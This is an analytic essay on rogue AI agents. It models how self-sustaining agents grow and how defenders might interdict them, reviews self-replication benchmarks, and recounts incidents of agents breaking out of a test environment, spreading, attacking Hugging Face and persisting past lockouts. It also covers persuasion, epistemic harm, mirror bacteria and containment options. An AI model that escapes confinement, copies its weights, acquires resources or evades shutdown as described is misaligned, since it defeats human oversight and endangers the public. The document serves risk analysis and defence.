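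The same arithmetic applies to total harm. If hardening cuts the damage from each attack to a tenth, but the number of attacks rises with the agent's stock, total damage returns to its old level after about 16 months.

Now suppose that 10 of the 15 percentage points come from theft and fraud, and 5 from paid work. Hardening that stopped all the theft and fraud would cut growth to 5 per cent, and the agent would need about 47 months to grow tenfold. Defenders could also seize part of the stock, for example by freezing accounts or shutting down servers. If they remove a share s each month, then

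net growth = (1 + g) × (1 − s) − 1

| | Nothing seized | 10% seized each month |
|---|---|---|
| Without hardening (15% growth) | Tenfold in about 16 months | Grows 3.5% a month, tenfold in about 67 months |
| With hardening (5% growth) | Tenfold in about 47 months | Shrinks 5.5% a month, halves in about a year |

In this example, hardening and seizure together stop the growth, but neither does so alone. To shrink a stock that grows at 15 per cent a month, defenders must seize more than 13 per cent of it every month. If hardening lowers the growth rate to 5 per cent, they need to seize just under 5 per cent. Hardening alone only slows the growth, but it makes interdiction feasible.

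Defenders could use that time to build stronger defences. If they strengthened everything by 5 per cent a month, an agent growing at the same rate would never catch up, but they would have to make their defences ten times as strong every four years. Some defences, such as data diodes, would not need this strengthening because they work equally well against attackers of any size. The fourth premise is a problem for defences that a larger attacker can overwhelm or wear down, such as bank security teams and the crews who restart substations.

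The table also assumes that defenders seize a fixed share of the stock, whereas a police unit can handle only a limited number of cases. Suppose the stock starts at 100 and the unit can remove 10 a month. If the agent grows at 5 per cent a month, it gains only 5 in the first month, so the stock shrinks. But if the unit starts after the stock has passed 200, which takes about 14 months, the agent gains more than 10 a month and the stock keeps growing.

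### What agents can do in tests

The growth model assumes that an agent can support and copy itself. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether an agent can obtain resources, copy a model's weights out of its developer's systems, run the copy on new machines, and stay there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested were not yet a credible threat, but were improving rapidly.

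The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran RepliBench on seven leading models. The models were good at obtaining computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. AISI cautions that a model could pass every separate task and still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each agent had to find a flaw in a web application on another computer, use it to extract a password, copy a model's weights across and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download and run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights,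 so they copied those of a Qwen model. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first prompt.

However, the targets were easy to attack. Each had a single simple flaw and no security monitoring, and stored its login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

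Such servers are scarce, so Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated cheap household devices instead. In their tests for Anthropic, a small model set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match the replication skill of much larger ones by the end of 2026. Replication across real devices may follow soon after.

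Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the only freely available model to complete the whole sequence was GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte. It spread across eight simulated devices whose access ports the researchers had left open, and it installed a much smaller model on them instead of a copy of itself. When the researchers ran a mid-sized model across 15 real television boxes, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly 18 words a minute. So far, the models reliable enough to replicate are too big for cheap devices.

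According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the same study, a small model became better at setting itself up when each generation passed its notes to the next. It succeeded 45 per cent of the time when it started from scratch, and between 61 and 84 per cent of the time with the notes.

These tests measure whether agents can replicate when told to, but fewer tests measure whether they would do so unprompted. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary jobs on a realistic cluster of servers, such as keeping a service running under heavy load. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to replicate. But starting another copy can be a sensible way to handle a heavy load, and it falls far short of escaping. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although the measured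 ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the only two studies of it conflicted. The grade reflects the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. The systems reviewed are also older than the best ones in the 2026 tests. Uuk and colleagues add that the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to test both realistically and responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see how far it spreads.

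Some companies now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has removed it from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

Governments and criminal groups also have reasons to build agents that can survive on their own. Some analysts expect "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. These agents would have to maintain their own computers, coordinate their copies, obtain money, evade shutdown and improve themselves. They might be feasible between 2028 and 2030 if the relevant skills doubled every seven or eight months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which would make them feasible sooner. Their operators might lose control of them, although early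 versions would probably struggle to survive once many defenders were trying to shut them down.

### What agents have done outside tests

No rogue agent is known to have sustained itself. Sourbut points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came closest to sustaining themselves. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* compares them with four requirements for an agent that can do so: it must earn money, control its own funds, buy computing power and replicate. The July agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. They did use machines without permission, and after Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they attacked OpenAI's infrastructure for another six days. But they were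 running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down once it noticed.

ITWeb understates the difficulty when it calls the remaining gap "procurement, not research" on the grounds that anyone can already buy a way for software to earn, hold and spend money. An agent would have to combine all four activities for months while making a profit and recovering from its own mistakes, and no public test has shown an agent doing this.

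A search of Anthropic's records also suggests that serious incidents were rare. After finding that its models had entered outside systems, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had selected, so the result depends partly on an Anthropic model's judgement of Anthropic's models.

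Other agents may have gone unnoticed. In October 2026, volunteers discovered a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud platform trying to get past the protections of a Chinese map service, apparently to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that the volunteers found no sign that the agents had entered private systems, but suspected that other fleets remained undiscovered. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of other companies' models. If outsiders can be the first to notice agents that are not trying to hide, the lack of known self-sustaining agents is only modest evidence that there are none.

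### Could richer opponents keep pace?

Legitimate companies and governments have far more money and computing power than any rogue agent. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out an idea that would let them keep this advantage. The idea is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much. The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it too. By the same reasoning, if people who hold 99 per cent of the world's resources copy the best strategy of an agent that holds 1 per cent, they should keep about 99 per cent.

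Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in arguments and listed many ways it could fail. Developers may find it easier to build AI that pursues a simple goal, such as profit, than AI that does what people really want. Humans need food, clean air and safety, and an agent that needs none of these can threaten to destroy them or take risks that people would not. Humans are also open to persuasion, and they may coordinate less easily and care less about the distant future than AIs do.

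Having more resources also helps only if people invest them. Suppose an agent starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows by 15 per cent a month, while everyone else's resources grow by 2 per cent a month, which is already extremely fast for an economy. If nothing stopped the agent, it would hold half of all resources after about 38 months. Even if both sides grew equally fast, the agent would become stronger in absolute terms, so society would have to spend part of its new wealth on stronger defences.

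In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objected that people cannot copy a strategy they do not understand, and that users' mistakes may hold back an AI that defers to them. Christiano replied that users could ask their AI to acquire influence that they can later use as they wish, and let it judge which resources matter. He acknowledged that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI.

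Christiano's reply is reasonable, but it does not support the claim that resilience is enough. If people keep up with a rogue agent by giving their own AI agents broad freedom to acquire resources, they accept much of the risk that made an autonomous defender unattractive. This approach also works only if those agents are reliably loyal.

### Costs, visibility and limits to growth

Paid work may be a poor way for a rogue agent to grow. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. To pay its rent and grow by 15 per cent, an agent would have to earn about $830 to $1,660 a month from each chip. But anyone can rent the same chip and run the same model, so competition should push the price of such work towards its cost. This supports hardening, because an agent that cannot earn much honestly depends on theft and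 fraud. The argument fails if the agent has a better model than its competitors or does not pay for its computing power.

Large models are also hard to hide, because moving one produces large file transfers and running one leaves unusual patterns of chip use. But Air and colleagues warn that ordinary AI companies produce the same signals all day. Air and colleagues' agents made each copy in 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. Visibility would limit a rogue agent's growth only if dangerous models stayed large and somebody acted on the warning signs, which would be interdiction.

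An agent may also stop growing when it runs out of vulnerable machines or people to defraud. This protects society only if the agent's maximum size is below the design basis. Suppose the design basis is ten times the agent's starting size. An agent that can grow only to five times its starting size would never reach it. But if the limit is 20 times and growth slows steadily as the agent approaches it, the agent that would have grown tenfold in 16 months still does so in about 21.

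For an agent that spreads across household devices, the limit on its total computing power matters more than its growth rate. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every four days, it would grow about 180-fold in a month, and seizing 10 per cent of them would make almost no difference. But household devices have little computing power. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf, an existing criminal network of hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies but would have no more computing power than about 40 leading data-centre chips. At the prices Air and colleagues give, anyone could rent 40 such chips for $100 to $160 an hour.

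Such a network would add little to the power of an agent that already had money. It would be dangerous mainly because its copies would be hard to remove: they would sit in homes all over the world, and any that survived could spread again. Zhou and Freeman recommend hardening systems against replicators, but also want people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. Hardening would limit the total number of copies as well as slow their growth. Some of the cheapest television boxes leave the factory with an access port open to anyone, and if manufacturers closed it before shipping, copies would have fewer devices to run on.

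## Harms that cannot be absorbed

The longer a rogue agent stays at large, the more chances it has to cause a harm nobody can recover from. A society can absorb a harm only if the damage is limited, the means of repair survive it, and the people who must make the repairs recognise that something has happened.

Maersk's recovery from NotPetya only just met all three conditions. The attack damaged only computers, one server in Ghana still held the login records, and thousands of dead screens made the damage obvious. If NotPetya had instead quietly altered cargo records for a year, staff would have had no reason to restore from backups, and the newer backups would have contained the same errors.

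Harms that fail a condition need different treatment. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. If people can recover from it, they should expect to do so about once a century. If they cannot, there is a 39 per cent chance of permanent loss within 50 years. Faster repairs do not lower that figure, so defenders have to reduce the annual chance of the disaster.

### Mirror bacteria

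Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite form. No such bacterium exists, and evolution could not produce one because it changes organisms in small steps. But chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Combining the two methods might produce a mirror cell.

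In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create a mirror cell, though some of them had hoped to do so themselves. They explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A healthy body kills the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, but mirror bacteria that entered the same way might multiply.

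Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. If such infections occurred, the damage would have no known limit. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, and resistant crops might protect some fields, but nobody could treat every forest and river while the bacteria spread and evolved.

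Laboratory safeguards offer limited reassurance. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but some cells might mutate and no longer need it. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so if one cell in a trillion mutated this way, each litre would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such cell. Several independent safeguards would make escape by mutation far less likely, but Adamala and colleagues point out that once the organism existed, someone could deliberately remove the safeguards without much difficulty.

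Some replies question whether mirror bacteria would thrive at all, since they could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat. Britain's scientific advisers also note that reversed molecules might hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a news report in Russian. Adamala and colleagues answer the point about nutrients by noting that common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and that engineers could give mirror bacteria the ability to digest ordinary sugar. Only building the organism would settle the question, so this uncertainty is a poor reason to go ahead.

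Other replies concern how much research to restrict. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to an article in Nature in which T. Zhu asks whether work on mirror molecules should stop as well. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most of that work, because mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make useful drugs. They oppose making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest monitoring who buys the components of mirror DNA.

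Restrictions on mirror biology have so far been patchy. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work would take a new law, and the policy generally allows researchers to design new organisms on a computer.

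The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, with few reliable warning signs before then. It therefore calls for the United States to renounce mirror life, even if it suspects others of pursuing it, and to work openly with China. Countermeasures and resilience would be only a limited fallback.

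Scientists' voluntary restraint on mirror bacteria has held so far. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes this to five conditions: researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, investors had no money in it, the field was small, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. This restraint would not bind a rogue AI agent, but it would still hinder one. Two of the 38 scientists estimated in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away. If nobody develops the missing methods, an agent would have to develop them itself, using laboratories and suppliers that people can inspect.

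### Permanent loss of political control

A society can lose its ability to recover even if nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's future, and of any realistic way to regain it. People disempowered in this way might still be prosperous.

Human dictatorships have rarely been permanent, because they depend on people who can change sides. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In Portugal, a dictatorship lasted 48 years before junior officers overthrew it in 1974. An AI that directly controlled weapons, police records and communications would not need soldiers or officers, and it would not grow old or have to arrange a succession.

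Spare capacity does not help if the attacker controls it too. The useful preparations keep force and essential services dependent on many people's consent, for example by requiring soldiers to arm weapons by hand. These measures must be in place before a takeover begins. Once it has begun, people must also stop it while courts, armies and broadcasters still answer to them.

### How persuasive AI has become

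An agent that could talk people into handing over power would not need to seize it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first published June 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

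In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders, except for the randomly chosen members of the public, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics.

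| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

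In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, most of the persuasive effect had worn off. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it was unusually long for such a study.

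### Is persuasion a route to power?

The changes of opinion in these results fall far short of political control. The participants were paid to read the messages and had little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade, and that getting people's attention may matter more than skill at persuading them. They also tested persuaders who were strangers to the participants, so a trusted friend might do better than either group.

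An agent would have to talk to a large share of voters to swing a close referendum. As a rough calculation, suppose that 10 million people are about to vote, and 52 per cent oppose a proposal the agent wants. The agent has to change just over 200,000 votes. If one in 20 conversations with opponents changes a vote, it has to talk to about 4 million of them, more than three-quarters of the total, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing a referendum with a stranger.

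It is less reassuring that the effect fades, because an agent trying to sway a vote needs it to hold only on the day people vote. An agent also does not always need to persuade millions of people. If it has the same one-in-20 chance with each of 50 officials who could approve a transfer or open a network, it has a 92 per cent chance of persuading at least one. Persuasion therefore seems an uncertain way to win over a country, but it could plausibly get an agent past a particular safeguard, a danger RAND's researchers also recognised.

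Verifying identity would stop some of these attempts. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with computer-generated fakes of his colleagues. Calling a colleague back on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. But identity checks do not reveal whether a real person is passing on an AI's arguments, and they do not help when people knowingly ask a chatbot for advice, as they often do.

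Two-person rules suit decisions made at a definite moment, such as a payment or a weapons launch, but have no obvious equivalent for public opinion.

The evidence is weakest for public education. Grant Ho and colleagues reported in 2025 that anti-phishing training at a large Californian healthcare provider lowered the rate at which employees fell for fake emails by only 1.7 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People who don't notice they have been misled will not start repairing the damage. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

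The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that messaging platforms could add another buffer by limiting how much any account sends and how quickly. This preset limit would work without anyone having to identify the agent. However, the slowed-down AI still matched elite debaters, and an agent could run thousands of accounts at once unless platforms verified their owners.

### When nobody knows what to repair

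Epistemic harm, the loss of shared, trustworthy information, is especially dangerous because every other defence depends on that information. Operators restart a pump because a gauge shows that it has stopped, and doctors vaccinate because they trust a trial. The Stuxnet worm exploited this dependence by replaying normal readings to the operators while it damaged their centrifuges.

An agent can also bury true information under false reports, without altering the genuine ones or disabling any equipment. Suppose an agency can check 20 reports of sabotage a day, and ten genuine ones arrive. If an agent adds ten false reports, inspectors still find all the genuine ones. If it adds 90, and inspectors cannot tell them apart, they find only about two.

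An effective remedy can fail because people distrust it. In 2003 leaders in northern Nigeria told parents to refuse polio vaccine because of rumours that it caused infertility. The state of Kano suspended vaccination for about 11 months, even though the vaccine, clinics and staff were still available. Polio spread from the region to roughly 20 countries that had been free of it.

Ordinary resilience measures can easily limit some epistemic damage. A water company can fit a mechanical gauge beside the electronic one and keep paper records. It can also have its sensors sign their readings cryptographically, which reveals any later alteration, though not a faulty sensor. These safeguards protect facts that can be measured, but they do much less to resolve disputes over whom to believe. A government that tried to settle such disputes by decree could easily make the distrust worse.

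### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without an attacker. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, might care less about its citizens, as some governments that depend on oil revenue already do. Each step in replacing people with AI can be voluntary and profitable, and anyone who refuses may lose out to a competitor who doesn't.

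This differs from epistemic harm because it could happen in a well-informed society. People might see the trend clearly and still find that each of them gains from the next step. Interdiction would not help, since no agent has gone rogue, and neither would locks and firewalls, since people hand over control themselves.

Disempowerment is far from certain. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, as long as people keep effective decision rights, have alternatives to the AI, and can revise the arrangement. People need these safeguards to repair the harm, and the safeguards decay if nobody uses them. A ministry could test them by running a department without its AI for a week each year, and failure would show that it had already lost some of its ability to change course.

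### Data, elections and savings

Some harms that look permanent can be repaired. If an agent steals people's savings, the loss is limited and they usually notice it. Banks normally have to refund payments that customers did not authorise, and deposit insurance covers most savers if a bank fails. An attack that erases the records of who owned what is harder to repair, because an insurer cannot repay unknown sums. Many American banks therefore store daily copies of their account data in offline vaults, under an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor.

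A stolen election can be repaired if the evidence and the courts survive. In February 2020 judges in Malawi annulled the previous year's presidential election, partly because officials had altered tally sheets with correction fluid. The opposition won the rerun in June. Paper ballots make altered records easier to detect. If an agent changes 2 per cent of the electronic records, comparing 200 randomly chosen records with the matching paper ballots has a 98 per cent chance of exposing at least one change.

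A society may be able to undo a false vote count but struggle to agree on whether manipulating voters changed the result, because manipulation leaves no record of how many votes it changed. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated online campaign for the winner. Romanians voted again in May 2025, but many disputed the annulment because nobody could show how much the campaign had affected the vote.

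People can repair only part of the harm from stolen private data. They can change their passwords and cancel their cards, but they cannot make a secret unknown again. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from the American government's personnel office, and those people cannot replace them. The damage to society is still usually limited. The best defence is to store less data, since an agent cannot steal records that an organisation has deleted.

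### Where interdiction could still help

The three conditions sort these harms as follows.

| Harm | What prevents recovery | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | The damage has no known limit | Prevention |
| Permanent loss of political control | The attacker takes over the means of repair | Prevention, then interdiction while institutions still work |
| Covert manipulation | The victims do not notice | Interdiction, with identity checks, speed limits and two-person rules |
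| Epistemic harm | Nobody knows what to repair or whom to trust | Independent records and sensors, and interdiction of the source |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose the ability to reverse it | Prevention through politics, since there is no attacker |
| Leaked secrets | Nothing restores secrecy | Prevention, by storing less |
| Stolen savings, passwords or vote counts | Nothing, if good records survive | Repair |

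Whether a harm that nobody can absorb requires an autonomous defender depends on how much time there is to stop it. Interdiction is useful only between the first sign of an attack and when the harm becomes irreversible. With mirror bacteria, that period could last years while someone gathers equipment and materials, so human inspectors would have time to act. After the bacteria had spread, even the fastest AI could not recall them. Human defenders are most likely to be too slow against a takeover of weapons and communications or a campaign of forged orders, which might leave only hours to respond.

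## What stopping a rogue agent requires

To stop a rogue agent, even with only hours to do so, people must detect it, work out what it is and who is responsible for it (attribution), cut it off (containment), remove every copy (eradication) and check that none is left (verification). A preset rule, a person with tools or an autonomous agent might do each of these five tasks. The case for an autonomous defender depends on showing that there is at least one task that neither rules nor people can do.

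### From alarm to containment

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed, and the agents broke out to look for answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event | Days before containment |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warns of suspicious activity; staff trace it to a test and let the test continue | 23 |
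| 5 July | After a second alarm, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline | 15 |
| 7 July | The tests resume | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment | 0 |

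Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Ordinary monitoring software detected the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the response was delayed. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as May, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages.

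A rule that paused every test after an alarm of this kind would probably have prevented the attack, and each false alarm would have wasted only some computing time. The same rule would be dangerous in a hospital, where pausing the wrong system could kill a patient, so people there have to judge each alarm.

Attribution was slow because OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half the evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen login credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents. Responding faster would not have given either company the other's evidence.

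OpenAI's account of these delays is more believable because it is unflattering, but outsiders have not checked most of it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alarm and the week OpenAI took to trace the attack to itself.

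The delays were longer in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the intrusion in August and emailed a government agency's general inbox on 10 September. The data were not sensitive, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "too long" and promised legal consequences.

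An autonomous defender might have found the intrusion sooner, but emailing a warning to the right person doesn't require AI. A legal deadline could shorten the delay in sending that warning. EU law, for example, already gives organisations 72 hours to report most personal data breaches to a regulator. A similar rule for AI companies would work best if every agency had a named contact for such warnings.

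### Deciding whom to blame

Blaming the wrong party for an attack could be worse than being slow to identify the right one. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the same attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

Smith and colleagues explored such a crisis in four exercises at RAND. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly policy analysts. Participants first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no known culprit. A simulated week later, they heard that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and that the agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

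Participants regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and would have mobilised to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. It would be very hard to do both, so participants asked for a private channel to Beijing that the two governments would set up in advance. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible and that leaders could order during the investigation, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

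Participants in the exercises wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but did not know which those were, whether a selective shutdown was possible or how to coordinate it with the companies involved. Some proposed building physical off switches into robots and vehicles. In every run, participants wanted to counterattack the agents but were unsure how. They also disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines, since the country might need some of them to recover.

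The scenario assumed that agents had already spread around the world, so the exercises provide no evidence of how likely that is. They also did not test whether any response would work. They do suggest that experienced officials would begin such a crisis without the lists, contacts and switches they needed. People could prepare all of these in advance without an autonomous AI.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

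Gruetzemacher's framework is meant for planning containment before a crisis. It first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. No response plan can help with the impossible ones, so the only defence is resilience that prevents them.

For the others, the framework prescribes circuit breakers against accidents and escalating steps against adversaries. A breaker should reset quickly, but if it fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Each step against an adversary should stay in place until people verify that the threat is gone. Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity.

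| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
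| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and factories, despite catastrophic side effects |

Leaders should move up a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. Stopping a capable agent does the least damage just after it has escaped, while it still depends on a few computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this period the "self-exfiltration window". Once the agent has spread to household devices or essential infrastructure, stopping it may take a Class 1 or Class 2 response.

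The July attack is hard to classify under this scheme because OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions as an adversary would, but were trying to solve a test. Someone has to decide whether an incident is an accident or an attack before choosing a response, yet the framework deliberately leaves out detection and verification. This gap is serious because a Class 2 shutdown requires great confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that leaders may not be able to reach that confidence quickly.

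The classes also measure damage to infrastructure but not the risk of losing control of the response, so AI countermeasures can appear in the lowest class, beside closer monitoring. Yet a badly controlled AI countermeasure might do more harm than a network shutdown.

### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice against an agent that had already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

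Nuclear weapons detonated in space create an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 of them to expose an area the size of the mainland United States to a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the pulse might destroy the power grid that people need but leave the agent's data centres working. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike.

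The internet has no central off switch. Twelve organisations run the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all 12 stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting networks would be harder, because they meet at more than 1,000 exchange points and are also linked by satellites and private cables. A shutdown would at best contain the agent, and people would have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet.

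Vermeer describes two hypothetical kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue agent needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the agent's copies and delete them. He calls both of them tools, but software that spreads by itself and fights an opponent is closer to an agent.

He considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, partly because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue agent would have to steal computing power. But a hunter AI would have to be strong enough to win and still obey humans. He suspects that it may not be possible to have both, because the controls that keep the hunter obedient could also slow it down. An off switch for the vermin would also be a weakness, because the rogue agent might find and use it.

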